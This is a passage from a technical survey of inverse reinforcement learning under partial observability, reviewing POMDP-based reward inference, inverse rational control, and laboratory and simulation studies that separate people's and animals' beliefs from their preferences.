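| Heaven/Hell | 18 | 11 | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 |
| Rock Sample | 16 | 2 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 |

On the grid, the computation took 78 seconds with the first list and 1.5 seconds with the third. It could handle Heaven/Hell only with the third list, and took 6.2 seconds.

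Infinitely many reward functions still satisfy the inequalities. Following Ng and Russell, the learner picks one under which the demonstrator's controller outperforms the alternatives by a large total margin. A penalty on large rewards pushes most of them to zero. Choi and Kim then solve the POMDP for the inferred reward and measure how much true reward the resulting policy earns. In the first four tasks, this policy earns as much as the demonstrator.

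This test can miss mistakes, as the Heaven/Hell problem illustrates. The agent knows its own position but not which of two squares is heaven, worth 1, and which is hell, worth −1. It can find out by visiting a priest on another square. The inferred reward function rewards the agent for moving in certain directions from certain squares, and Choi and Kim say that it exactly describes the demonstrator's route, first to the priest and then to heaven. Such a function works perfectly while the task stays the same. But if it rewards the steps towards the priest, a machine that already knew where heaven was would still make the detour. The learner would have mistaken the demonstrator's search for information for a preference for visiting the priest, even though it had the right observation model.

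In Rock Sample, a rover with a noisy long-range sensor explores a map of 16 squares with three rocks. It receives a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for sampling a bad one, and 1 for leaving the map by the right-hand edge. The demonstrator's policy was worth about 21.1, and the policy computed from the inferred reward was worth 13.4 less. The inferred reward met the learner's requirement that the demonstrator's controller be optimal under it, but this much worse policy was also optimal under it. Choi and Kim suspect that the problem lies in the rule for choosing among the rewards that meet this requirement.

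### Starting from recorded episodes

More often the learner has only examples of behaviour. Choi and Kim's second group of algorithms needs the demonstrator's actions and the signals it received. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "samples a bad rock", and the learner has to find the weights. It proceeds as follows:

1. Rebuild the demonstrator's belief at every step with Bayes' theorem.
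2. Guess a set of weights and solve the POMDP to find the best policy for them.
3. Find new weights under which the demonstrator does better than every policy found so far, by as large a margin as possible.
4. Solve the POMDP again for the new weights, and repeat until the latest policy nearly matches the demonstrator or the learner reaches a set number of rounds.

One of the three versions compares the demonstrator with the other policies by their values under the current weights. The other two compare feature totals, the discounted number of times each feature occurs, and differ only in how they calculate the new weights. One solves an optimisation problem, and the other uses a geometric projection, which takes less computation.

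Each experiment used 2,000 belief trajectories, cut off after 20 to 300 steps depending on the task. All three versions matched or nearly matched the demonstrator in the three small tasks. In Heaven/Hell, the two versions that compare feature totals matched the demonstrator's value of 8.64 with every set of features, while the version that compares values fell to 5.70 with one set. Rock Sample was again the hardest task. The table gives the true value of the final policy on Rock Sample, where the demonstrator's value was 21.11.

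| Features available to the learner | Comparing values | Comparing feature totals | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the true reward needs | 20.84 | 20.05 | 20.38 |
| The same, with some redundant ones | 20.83 | 20.62 | 20.16 |
| 1,024, for single pairs of state and action | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 |

The good results in the first row depend on the designer having told the learner which distinctions matter. Without that help, the version that compares values did far worse than a rover that does nothing. Choi and Kim's explanation is that very wrong weights can make two different policies look almost equally valuable, whereas a difference in feature totals does not depend on the weights.

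The calculations were also slow. With 1,024 features, the version that compares values needed more than eight hours per run on Rock Sample, a problem with only 129 states. Solving POMDPs took 79% of the computing time on average, and more than 95% in every experiment on the grid. Choi and Kim note that inferred rewards tend to be complicated, which makes the POMDPs that use them harder to solve than the original.

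A more basic limit is that the first step needs the demonstrator's signals. In the Tiger task, the data include every sound the agent heard, so Choi and Kim's algorithms do not infer a positive reward for listening. The algorithms cannot recover missing sounds from the actions.

A learner that has the observation model but not the sounds could average the probability of the agent's actions over every sequence of sounds the agent might have heard. Suppose the tiger is on the left, and the agent listens twice and then opens the right-hand door. If the agent waits for two agreeing sounds, each correct with probability 0.85, the probability of these actions is 0.85², or about 0.72. If it opens a door after a single sound, the probability is zero. The actions can therefore still help the learner tell one plan from another. But the number of possible histories doubles with every sound and reaches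 1,024 after ten. The learner also needs the observation model to compute the average, and the learner at the parked van does not have it.

### A demonstrator that sees more than the learner

*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) tests the case where the demonstrator knows the full state and the learner does not. The learner has the demonstrator's actions, but for each position it has only what an agent with limited sensors would observe there. It searches for reward weights under which an agent with those sensors would collect the same feature totals as the demonstrator.

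Many policies can collect the same totals, so the learner chooses the one with the highest causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable each action is given what has happened so far. Older methods used the entropy of whole paths, which at each step also involves decisions the agent has yet to make. The resulting optimisation problem is harder and can have several local optima even in an MDP. Causal entropy removes this difficulty for MDPs.

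Limited sensors bring the difficulty back, because the policy has to use the same action probabilities in all states that look alike. Djeumou and colleagues deal with it by solving a series of linear approximations. Each one allows only small changes to the current policy, and the program accepts a change only if an exact calculation confirms that it improves the policy. This finds a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall, but it scales well. The program found policies for problems with about 20,000 and 36,000 states within an hour, while SARSOP, a leading POMDP solver, found none in that time.

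The learner can also use a task specification written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid this" or "eventually reach that". In the main experiment, an agent has to leave a 14-cell maze quickly and stay out of two bad cells. It can see only the walls around it, and six of the cells look identical. The specification requires the learned policy to avoid the bad cells with probability at least 0.9.

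Without the specification, a learner with no memory earned 57% less reward when its demonstrator had full information than when the demonstrator had the learner's limited sensors. For a learner with ten memory states, the drop was 18%. The learner's sensors were the same in both cases, so the demonstrator's extra information caused these drops. Memory helps because an agent that remembers where it has been can tell apart some cells that look identical.

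With the specification, the demonstrator's extra information made almost no difference. However, the designer used the specification to tell the learner that the bad cells are bad, which is part of what it was meant to learn. The result therefore shows that prior knowledge of the goal can make up for misleading demonstrations, not that the learner can extract the goal from them.

The threshold matters too. For the blind car at the parked van, where a pedestrian is present on 10% of passes, requiring a 0.9 probability of avoiding a collision on each pass would not change the car's behavior, because a car that never brakes already meets that threshold. A threshold of 0.95 would force the car to brake on at least half of all passes. The designer would have to choose a threshold based on how bad a collision is, which the learner was supposed to infer.

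### Learning the environment from an expert's choices

Djeumou and colleagues, like Choi and Kim, assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities and the observation model. Makino and Takeuchi (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, drop part of this assumption. They point out that an expert's actions contain information about the environment as well as the reward. For instance, someone who opens a door after two sounds must think the sounds are fairly reliable.

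Their likelihood has two factors. The first is the probability of the signals given the actions, which could be estimated from any record of the environment, no matter who was acting. The second is the probability of the actions given the expert's beliefs, under the softmax rule. For each candidate set of parameters, the learner solves the POMDP, recalculates the beliefs and checks how well the parameters explain both the signals and the actions.

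Their version of the Tiger task has four unknowns: the probability that the tiger is on the left, the reliability of the sounds on each side, and the reward for meeting the tiger. Each of the 100 demonstrations had 100 steps. The true reward for meeting the tiger was −100. The learner's prior for it was centred on −50, and its estimates averaged −86 with one algorithm and −82 with the other. The typical error in the reliability of the sounds was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for methods that used only the first factor. The policies based on the new estimates earned 1.04 and 1.09 per step on average, close to the expert's 1.15, while the older methods earned −0.13 and −8.58.

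This success depends on the learner already knowing the states, actions and signals, the rewards for listening and for opening the safe door, and how random the expert's choices are. The learner also assumes that the expert knows the true probabilities, a form of rational expectations. The known rewards prevent the trade-off between beliefs and stakes described earlier, because a different belief could explain the same choices only if the reward for listening depended on where the tiger is, and here that reward is always −1. The record also includes the sounds, so this method, too, needs the demonstrator's observations.

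A second experiment used a ticket-selling dialogue system with 192 hidden states and 15 unknown parameters. The parameters described the customers' preferred routes, their ways of talking and errors in voice recognition, and none of them was a reward. The learner did significantly better than one that used only the customers' responses, but not as well as the expert. Makino and Takeuchi left out their more thorough sampling algorithm because it would have taken too much computing time.

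### Demonstrators with mistaken beliefs about their actions

Ordinary people often do not know how their environment works. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who are wrong about what their actions do. First, the person performs tasks whose rewards the learner knows, and the learner infers what the person thinks each action does. The learner then holds those beliefs fixed and infers the rewards in new tasks.

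Suppose a driver always brakes early. The driver may dislike hard braking or may think the brakes are weak. If an instructor asks the driver to stop exactly at a white line and the car stops well short every time, the second explanation becomes more likely. The learner can then account for this mistaken belief when it interprets the driver's behaviour on the road.

The learner needs several training tasks with different goals, because any behaviour in a single task would fit a person who believes that every action leads straight to the goal. The learner can also assume that the person believes each action has the real effect of some available action, possibly a different one.

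Reddy and colleagues tested this in a grid of 49 squares with simulated users who had mixed up the buttons, so that "left" might move them down. A standard IRL learner, which assumed that the users knew the buttons, failed to learn their rewards. A learner that first inferred the mix-up recovered accurate ones. Another, which estimated the rewards and the users' beliefs about the buttons together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

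In another study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with three thrusters. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game, so the program inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. It then replaced each of their actions with the one whose real effect was closest to what they seemed to expect. With this help, they landed much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

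Nobody knows what the players actually believed about the game's physics, so the improved landings are indirect evidence. The help also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier for anyone, whatever they believed. And a player who understood gravity perfectly but reacted to where the craft had been a moment earlier could also look like someone who expected a slower game.

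The two-step method relies on the demonstrator's beliefs lasting from one task to the next. A driver who thinks the brakes are weak will probably still think so tomorrow, but what the driver sees behind the van changes with every pass. From training tasks, the learner could at best build an observation model of how well the driver usually sees, which would not tell it what the driver saw on a particular pass.

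### When the learner's own view is blocked or noisy

Other methods are for a learner with a poor view of a demonstrator that sees everything. Osa and colleagues' examples include Kitani and colleagues (2012), who forecast people's movements from noisy images, and Bogert and Doshi (2014), whose robot has to get past a patrol, as in the earlier example.

Bogert and Doshi first compared the patrollers with candidate policies only in the places the robot could see, as *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. A later method accounts for what the robot could not see with a weighted average over the routes the patrollers might have taken. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) applies this idea to a robot arm that sorts onions on a conveyor belt, partly out of the learner's sight.

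In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, Shahryari and Doshi (2017) let the learner use sound as well as vision. The learner is an intruder robot that hides in a room and has to reach a goal without the patroller seeing it. The patroller's movement is a quarter as loud at twice the distance, so one reading gives a rough distance, and a rise or fall in loudness shows whether the patroller is approaching. Kitani and colleagues' model linked observations only to a person's location, while this one also links them to the action.

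The algorithm starts with random reward weights and works out how a patroller with that reward would move. It uses this policy and the sounds to estimate how probable each possible route was. It then adjusts the weights to fit those routes and repeats the process. A simpler method picks the most likely position and action at each moment separately, so it may produce a route that no patroller would follow.

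In tests with real robots, the full algorithm succeeded in 7 runs out of 10, the simpler method in 4, and an attack at a random time in 1. The gap between 7 and 4 could easily be luck, because if the two methods were equally good, the full algorithm would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The advantage over a random attack is less likely to be luck, since the corresponding probability is about 1%. In simulations, the full algorithm's lead over the simpler method grew as the noise increased.

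*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) handles gaps and noise in the learner's observations together. It reports much better accuracy and speed than the earlier gap-filling approach on a toy problem and on onion sorting. It assumes that the learner knows its own observation model, which is milder than assuming it knows the demonstrator's, because a robot's owner can test its camera and microphone against known positions.

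These methods recover missing parts of the demonstrator's path, but not the reasons the demonstrator took it. If a patroller turned back because of a noise that only the patroller could hear, the algorithm might reconstruct the turn correctly and still infer that the patroller dislikes that end of the hallway.

### Methods that do without beliefs

Because solving POMDPs is slow, several newer methods avoid calculating beliefs. In some tasks, the learner lacks a summary of what the demonstrator has already done. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a simulated office where an agent earns a reward for reaching a desk only if it has fetched coffee first. Someone who looks only at the agent's position cannot tell why it sometimes passes the desk and sometimes stops there.

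Their learner first builds a reward machine, a small chart that tracks progress through the task, and then infers a reward for each combination of position and progress. It learned all four multi-step tasks in the office, while two standard IRL methods failed on every one. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) proves that a learner can recover the true reward machine, or one that fits the data equally well, if it knows how the demonstrator acts after every possible history up to a certain finite length.

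A reward machine works when the record contains whatever caused the behaviour to change. The learner can discover that the visit to the coffee machine matters because the visit is in the record. In the van example, the record includes the braking but not the hidden pedestrian who caused it.

*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) starts from a POMDP, but its agent condenses observations into an estimated state and plans ahead from it. The demonstrations contain states without actions, and the paper avoids full observation histories because they would quickly become unmanageable. This makes the method more practical for robots, but the learner still lacks any information that affected the demonstrator and was not in the recorded states.

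Krishnamurthy's approach, described earlier, also avoids solving POMDPs, but it covers only stopping problems. Inverse rational control, which researchers use in laboratory tasks, still uses a POMDP but saves time by first learning a map from possible rewards to the best policy for each.

### Simulations with the true observation model

In simulation, unlike in studies of people, the true reward is known, so Choi and Kim could measure the loss exactly when their learner failed on Rock Sample. They could also rule out a wrong observation model as the cause, because the same model produced the demonstrations and interpreted them. For the same reason, their experiments cannot show how the method would perform if the designer had misjudged what the demonstrator could sense.

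The Tiger task illustrates how far wrong a learner can go when it misjudges the agent's sensors. Suppose the agent hears correctly 85% of the time, but the learner believes the figure is 65%. The learner knows every reward except the penalty for meeting the tiger. The agent opens a door after two agreeing sounds, when it is 97% sure where the tiger is, but the learner calculates only 78%. With a discount factor of 0.75, listening forever would give the agent a total reward of −4, so opening the door must be worth at least that much. The learner therefore concludes that the penalty is at most 52, which rules out the true value of 100. With the correct figure for the agent's hearing, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 450.

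If the record included the tiger's position, the learner could count how often the sounds were right and correct its model. This also requires a record of what the demonstrator perceived, which is available for a simulated agent but not for a person.

Simulations can also test the effect of wrong assumptions by giving the demonstrator different senses or beliefs from those in the learner's model. Djeumou and colleagues did this with their fully informed demonstrator, and Reddy and colleagues did it with the mixed-up buttons. The designers chose the mismatch in both cases, so these simulations cannot show how large such mismatches are in people.

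## Laboratory experiments that control what the subject sees

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what appears on the screen, when it appears and how clear it is, so the record can include the signals as well as the actions. If an experimenter built the street with the parked van in a driving simulator, the record would show for each pass whether a pedestrian was there and how much of the pedestrian was visible through the van's windows.

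It would not show how the driver interpreted this. Two people can get different impressions from the same faint shape, and subjects may misunderstand how a task works. A laboratory experiment therefore provides only part of the observation model, and the learner has to estimate the rest along with the rewards. But the experimenter can change only the signals, which can distinguish explanations that would look the same on an ordinary road.

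### Inverse rational control

Inverse rational control estimates a subject's beliefs and rewards together. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) assumes that animals are rational, meaning that they act optimally according to their own model of the task, even if that model is wrong. An animal that keeps going back to an empty feeder may be rational in this sense if it believes food returns quickly.

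The learner starts with a family of POMDPs that have the same structure but differ in a list of numbers, θ. Some of these are rewards and costs. Others describe how the subject thinks the world changes and how reliable it thinks its senses are. A separate list, φ, holds the true values for the task, which the experimenter knows. The learner then takes four steps:

1. Train one policy that covers the whole family, with θ as an input.
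2. Guess a θ and work out what a subject with that θ would have believed at each moment.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are, given those beliefs.
4. Adjust θ to make the record more probable, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate settles.

The first step trains a neural network on tasks with many different values of θ, so that it can supply a near-optimal policy for any θ in the range. This makes the method practical because the learner doesn't have to solve a new POMDP for every guess at θ.

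Step 2 requires the signals, and the versions of the method differ in how they get them. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that the uncertainty comes mainly from the cues on display, which the experimenter can see, and not from noise in the animal's nervous system. When the noise is internal, Daptardar and colleagues fill in the most probable signal at each step. With the usual bell-shaped noise this is the true value, so the learner in effect treats the animal's senses as accurate on every occasion, although the animal itself allows for errors. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also called *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, instead draw 50 possible sequences of signals and look for the θ that maximises the average of

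Σ [ ln O(o | s, θ) + ln π(a | b, θ) ]

The sum runs over time steps. Its first term is higher when the imagined signals o are probable given the true states s, and its second is higher when the recorded actions a are probable under the beliefs b that those signals would have produced. This is a practical version of the averaging over unheard sounds described earlier for the Tiger task.

Daptardar and colleagues say that finding both the rewards and the subject's model of the world is in general ill-posed, and becomes solvable only if the model is sufficiently constrained. Their constraint is a family of POMDPs. If a real animal has a belief or preference that no member of the family has, the learner will still return the member that fits best. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to real data does not show that the animal belongs to the family.

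### Foraging between two boxes

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. The animal can wait, walk between the boxes or press a button to open one. It gets a reward of 1 for food and 0.2 for resting in the middle, and loses 0.3 for pressing the button and 0.2 for each step of the walk. The animal knows all this but has some of the probabilities wrong.

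| Chance per time step | True value | What the animal assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

It also thinks the colours are more informative than they are.

A learner that assumed the animal knew the true probabilities would get the costs wrong. Suppose the animal has just emptied box 1 and, leaving aside the colours and everything after the next press, that pressing is worthwhile once the chance of food is above 0.3. The animal puts this chance at 0.20 after one time step and 0.34 after two, so it presses after two. The true chance after two steps is only 0.27, so the learner would infer that the button costs at most 0.27.

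Inverse rational control can distinguish an animal that finds the button easy to press from one that believes the box refills quickly, because these affect different choices. If the button is easy to press, the animal is readier to press it at any time, even when the colours give only a weak hint. A belief that the box refills quickly affects the animal's choices most just after it has emptied a box.

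With 5,000 time steps of data, the estimates came close to the animal's real beliefs and costs, and the remaining errors offset each other. The estimated animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real one did, which would make it press more, but its higher button cost made it press less. When Wu and colleagues simulated a new animal with the estimated values, it pressed, walked and waited about as often as the original. Matching behaviour therefore does not show that each estimate is right, even when the learner has the correct family of models.

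Brain recordings could provide a separate check, since the learner doesn't use them to estimate the beliefs. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) shows how to look for the inferred beliefs in neural activity and reports success on the foraging task. But the neural data came from simulated agents too, so this is evidence that the analysis works when its assumptions hold, not that an animal's brain represents these beliefs.

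Animal experiments have begun to vary rewards and sensory cues separately. In *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, three macaques foraged while the researchers independently changed the timing of the food and the reliability of the cues. The animals' choices depended jointly on timing, uncertainty and the cost of acting, as well as on how much food was available. Changing the cues without changing the food is useful for inferring rewards because it should change what the animal believes but not what it wants.

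### Catching fireflies

In another task, a target called a firefly flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual world. The subject uses a joystick to steer to where the firefly appeared and gets a reward for stopping close enough. There are no landmarks, so the subject can track its position only by optic flow, the way the texture of the ground streams past, and it gradually becomes less sure of where it is. The experimenter knows exactly where the subject and the firefly are.

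The learner's observation model assumes that subjects use optic flow, and *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* tested this with monkeys and people. Both corrected their steering when the researchers pushed them off course and adapted when the joystick's sensitivity changed. Monkeys did worse when the optic flow was sparser, and people did worse without it.

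Kwon and colleagues simulated 500 attempts to catch a firefly, each with about 5 to 15 recorded steps, and closely recovered the simulated subject's beliefs and costs. In Daptardar and colleagues' simulations, the 95% confidence intervals almost always contained the true values, and the estimated beliefs about position closely followed the real ones.

Chen (2022) applied the method to real monkeys in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*. The results suggest that when the controls behave unexpectedly, monkeys change how much they rely on what they see, and that they value targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The inferred values are less certain than in the simulations, because nobody knows what the monkeys believed or valued. A monkey that finds it hard to judge its heading after a turn might seem to value targets to the side less, unless the model represents that difficulty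 correctly.

In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare 14 autistic people with 25 others. The autistic participants took more curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. The model had separate values for moving forward and for turning, including how strong the participant thought the joystick's effect was, how noisy their vision and movements were, and how much they minded moving the joystick.

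No single value clearly separated the groups, because the differences were small compared with the uncertainty about each person. Chen, Noel and colleagues separated the groups better by looking at all the values together. The value that contributed most was how much participants thought they turned for a given joystick movement. The researchers conclude that autistic participants underestimated how fast they were turning and were also less reluctant to move the joystick.

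One of these conclusions is about belief and the other is about preference, but either could make a person turn more sharply. Someone who perceives only 80% of each turn will turn 37.5 degrees when they mean to turn 30, and someone who finds turning easy may also turn sharply. This overlap may be why the separate estimates were so uncertain while the combination was more informative. The researchers chose the combination that best separated these 39 people, so some of the separation may be due to chance. A new group of participants would provide a better test.

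One way to check such inferences is to give people a goal and see whether the learner can identify it. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* did this with a task that subjects could perform using either of two objectives. The researchers first used simulations to find behavioural signs that would distinguish the two. They then told human participants which objective to use and confirmed that the signs identified it. After that, they applied the method to monkeys, who cannot follow such instructions. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, though the test covered only two objectives.

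### Poor eyesight or reluctance to move

Suppose someone has to follow a moving dot with a computer mouse and always lags behind. They may have trouble seeing the dot, or they may see it well and not want to make the effort.

A simple model shows how similar the two can look. At each step, the person moves their estimate of the dot's position part of the way towards what they see, then moves the mouse part of the way towards that estimate. Ann sees poorly and moves her estimate only 50% of the way, but moves the mouse 80% of the way. Ben sees well and moves his estimate 80% of the way, but moves the mouse only 50% of the way. If the dot jumps and then stays still, both have closed 40% of the gap after one step and 68% after two, and their average paths are identical at every later step.

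Making the dot clearer distinguishes Ann from Ben. If both now correct their estimates by 90%, Ann closes 72% of the gap on the first step and Ben only 45%. Seeing better hardly helps Ben because he is still as reluctant to move. Ann's hand would also have wobbled more in the original task, because she made larger errors in seeing the dot, but an unsteady hand may also cause a wobble.

*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) applied this approach to data from three people who tracked blurred blobs on a noisy background. The blobs came in six widths, and the wider ones were harder to see. The learner allowed perceptual uncertainty to differ between widths but assumed that the cost of effort and the unsteadiness of the hand stayed the same. The same people had also taken a standard vision test with the same blobs,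 in which they only judged which of two positions was further to one side. This test gave a separate measure of how well they could see.

Straub and Rothkopf compared four models. In the simplest, every error comes from perception. The second adds random variation in hand movements, the third adds a penalty for effort, and the fourth also allows people to be wrong about how the blob moves. The fourth model predicted the tracking data far better than the simplest one for all three people. According to its estimates, two of the three believed that the blob had some momentum, although each of its movements was independent of the last.

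The simplest and fullest models both gave much the same order of difficulty for the blobs as the vision test, but higher estimates of perceptual uncertainty. For the five clearer blobs, the simplest model's estimates averaged 3.46 times the vision test's values, and the fullest model's averaged 2.39 times. For the faintest blob, the ratios were 5.87 and 4.40. The original publication reported much closer agreement, with ratios of 1.73 and 1.20 for the clearer blobs. Straub and Rothkopf (2024) explained in a *Correction* that their program had multiplied by √2 where it should have divided.

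Accounting for effort therefore removes some of the error but leaves the estimate more than twice as high as the vision test's. Part of the gap may not be an error, because different vision tests often disagree. Straub and Rothkopf also suggest that people might have given up tracking the faintest blob although they could still see it. In that case, people's reluctance to make an effort would have varied between blobs, and the learner would have attributed some of it to poor eyesight.

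People may also move to see better. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) simulates an agent that has to reach a target in a room with one light. The agent's sense of its own position gets worse with distance from the light, so it first goes towards the light to find out where it is and then turns back to the target. A standard learner without a model of the agent's senses inferred that the agent wanted to be on the bright side of the room, although the agent has no liking for the light itself. This is the same mistake as inferring that the agent in the Tiger task likes to listen.

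The new method correctly attributed the detour to uncertainty. The learner sees only the agent's path, and keeps a range of beliefs the agent might hold at each moment. It uses this range to predict the agent's next position, then updates the range by comparing the prediction with the recorded path. In a simulated arm-reaching task, the typical error in the estimated costs and noise levels was 11%, compared with 93% for the standard method. In a navigation task it was 31%, compared with 199%.

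These simulated agents behaved as the learner's model assumed. The method also represents a belief as a best guess with a margin of error, and Straub, Koeppl and colleagues expect it to be inaccurate when an agent has two or more separate possibilities in mind. The driver at the van has such a belief, since either someone is about to step out or nobody is.

### Expectations, effort and learning

Saving effort can also produce the same behaviour as an expectation about the task. Suppose two people slide a puck towards a target and both send it only 80% of the way on average. One expects targets to be near and combines this expectation with what they see. The other judges the distance correctly but pushes the puck less hard to save effort.

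Making the target blurrier separates the two explanations. In a simple Gaussian model where the first person's expectation is centred on zero distance, doubling the visual error reduces the weight they give to what they see from 80% to 50%. They then send the puck only half the way. The second person has no such expectation and still sends it 80% of the way. *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) reports that data with several levels of perceptual uncertainty can resolve this ambiguity.

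They also reanalysed several published experiments. In most tasks, people's expectations matched the real distribution of targets well, which supports the assumption of rational expectations for simple tasks. This assumption did not hold for the professional tennis players in the earlier example, but they faced an opponent and far more situations. None of the behaviour was best explained by the usual model, in which the penalty for an error grows with its square and is the same in both directions. In most cases, the best model included a penalty for effort.

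*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. As in inverse rational control, a neural network learns in advance the best action for a range of beliefs and costs. Training takes about 10 minutes, and the learner can then analyse 60 trials from one person in about 10 seconds, which makes it easy to test many cost functions.

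A person who is still learning a task presents a similar problem. *Learning vs. minding* considers someone who has to hold an object steady while a force pushes it away. How hard they push back depends on how much of the force they have learned to expect and on how much they mind an error compared with effort. In the paper's formula, with the force and the effect of pushing both set to 1, the strength of the response is

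K = ε + √(ε² + q/r)

Here ε is the proportion of the force the person has learned to expect, q is the penalty for errors and r is the penalty for effort. Someone who expects the full force (ε = 1) and has a q/r of 3 gives a response of 3. Someone who expects only half of it (ε = 0.5) and has a q/r of 6 also gives 3, so the two people move identically. Without the force, there is nothing to learn and the response is √(q/r), or about 1.7 for the first person and 2.4 for the second. Observing people before the force is switched on would therefore help show how much of a later change is due to learning.

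### People as observers

Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied how people make judgements of this kind about each other. Participants watched a student walk across a campus to get lunch from a food truck. There were three kinds of truck but only two parking places. The participants could see both places, but a building could hide one of them from the student.

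In the best-known example, the student can see a Korean truck but walks past it to look behind the building, where a Lebanese truck is parked. The student then turns back and goes to the Korean truck. Most people conclude that the student wanted the Mexican truck, which isn't there, and hoped to find it behind the building. A student who liked Korean food best would have had no reason to look, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the Lebanese truck.

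The size of the inferred preference depends on what the student expected. Suppose that looking round the building takes 2 units of effort and the student thinks there is a one in three chance of finding the Mexican truck. The detour is worthwhile only if Mexican food is worth at least 6 units more than Korean. With a two in three chance, 3 units would be enough. Beliefs and stakes trade off here again, so the researchers asked participants to judge both what the student wanted and what the student had expected to find.

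Baker and colleagues model the student as a POMDP agent and use Bayes' theorem to infer the student's beliefs and desires together. They compared this model with simplified versions, including one in which the student always knows where the trucks are and one in which walking carries no penalty. They also tested a rule based only on features of the movement, such as which truck the student approached. The full model matched people's judgements more closely than the alternatives. The version in which the student always knows where the trucks are cannot explain the detour, because such a student would have gone straight to the Korean truck.

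In a second experiment, participants knew the student's preferences but could not see the trucks, and had to infer from the student's path what the student had seen. This is the same idea as using a known reward to infer beliefs, and the model also captured the participants' inferences.

These results show that people's judgements follow the model's logic. They don't show that people would judge a real student correctly, because the student in the experiment was fictional and had no real lunch preferences. The setting was also simple. Wu and colleagues point out that its hidden facts stay fixed and become fully known once the agent sees them, whereas in their own task food keeps appearing in and disappearing from boxes and the cues are never certain.

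In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built similar models to learn preferences from people who make mistakes. Their learner allows for false beliefs and for time inconsistency, where a person makes a plan and then gives in to something more immediate. Human participants given the same observations as the learner also explained choices by systematic errors, and seemed to account for them when judging what the person wanted.

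Such a model changes the result in the earlier example of the closed cafe. After ten trips, two of them to a closed cafe, a learner that assumed the person had full knowledge assigned a probability of 59% to the person wanting a drink and 41% to the person liking the walk. If the learner also includes a third explanation, that the person wants a drink but doesn't know the opening hours, and starts with equal probabilities for all three, the third explanation's probability rises to 85% after the same trips. The total probability that the person wants a drink is then 94%.

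However, adding more kinds of error also makes more explanations possible. If someone walks past one doughnut shop and stops at another further on, they may have intended to eat something healthier and given in to temptation, or they may not have noticed the first shop. We can't tell which from a single trip, but telling the person about the first shop would help. It would change the behaviour of someone who hadn't noticed the shop, but not necessarily of someone who was trying to resist.

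### From small tasks to ordinary life

Laboratory tasks can reproduce important parts of ordinary behaviour. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes an experiment in which people watched two places for events of uncertain length. They gradually learned how long the events usually lasted, and where they looked depended on what they expected at that moment, not on anything in the image. The paper compares this behaviour with checking which way pedestrians are walking before crossing a busy street.

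The estimates themselves are harder to transfer. A person's effort in moving a mouse is a poor guide to their effort in turning a steering wheel. Attention may also change with the stakes, as in the ball-counting experiment, so a simulator where nobody can get hurt may not show how well a driver sees on a real road.

A larger difference is that the experimenter knows what the subject might be responding to. The animal in the foraging task has two boxes, a few colours and a short list of costs, whereas nobody can list everything on a street that might make a driver brake. Adding more possible causes to the model would not solve this, because models with many unknown values are more likely to have several solutions that fit equally well, as Straub, Koeppl and colleagues note.

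The manipulations do carry over to ordinary life, where what people can see sometimes changes while the stakes stay much the same. For example, a van without windows may some mornings park where a van with windows usually stands, blocking the driver's view as the screen did on the test track. A driver who then brakes every time, knowing that a pedestrian is there on 10% of passes, must put the collision penalty at no less than ten times the braking penalty. The learner needs only a record of which van was there, but it has to assume that pedestrians are equally common behind both and that the driver knows how common they are.

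## Reading hidden hazards from how other people act

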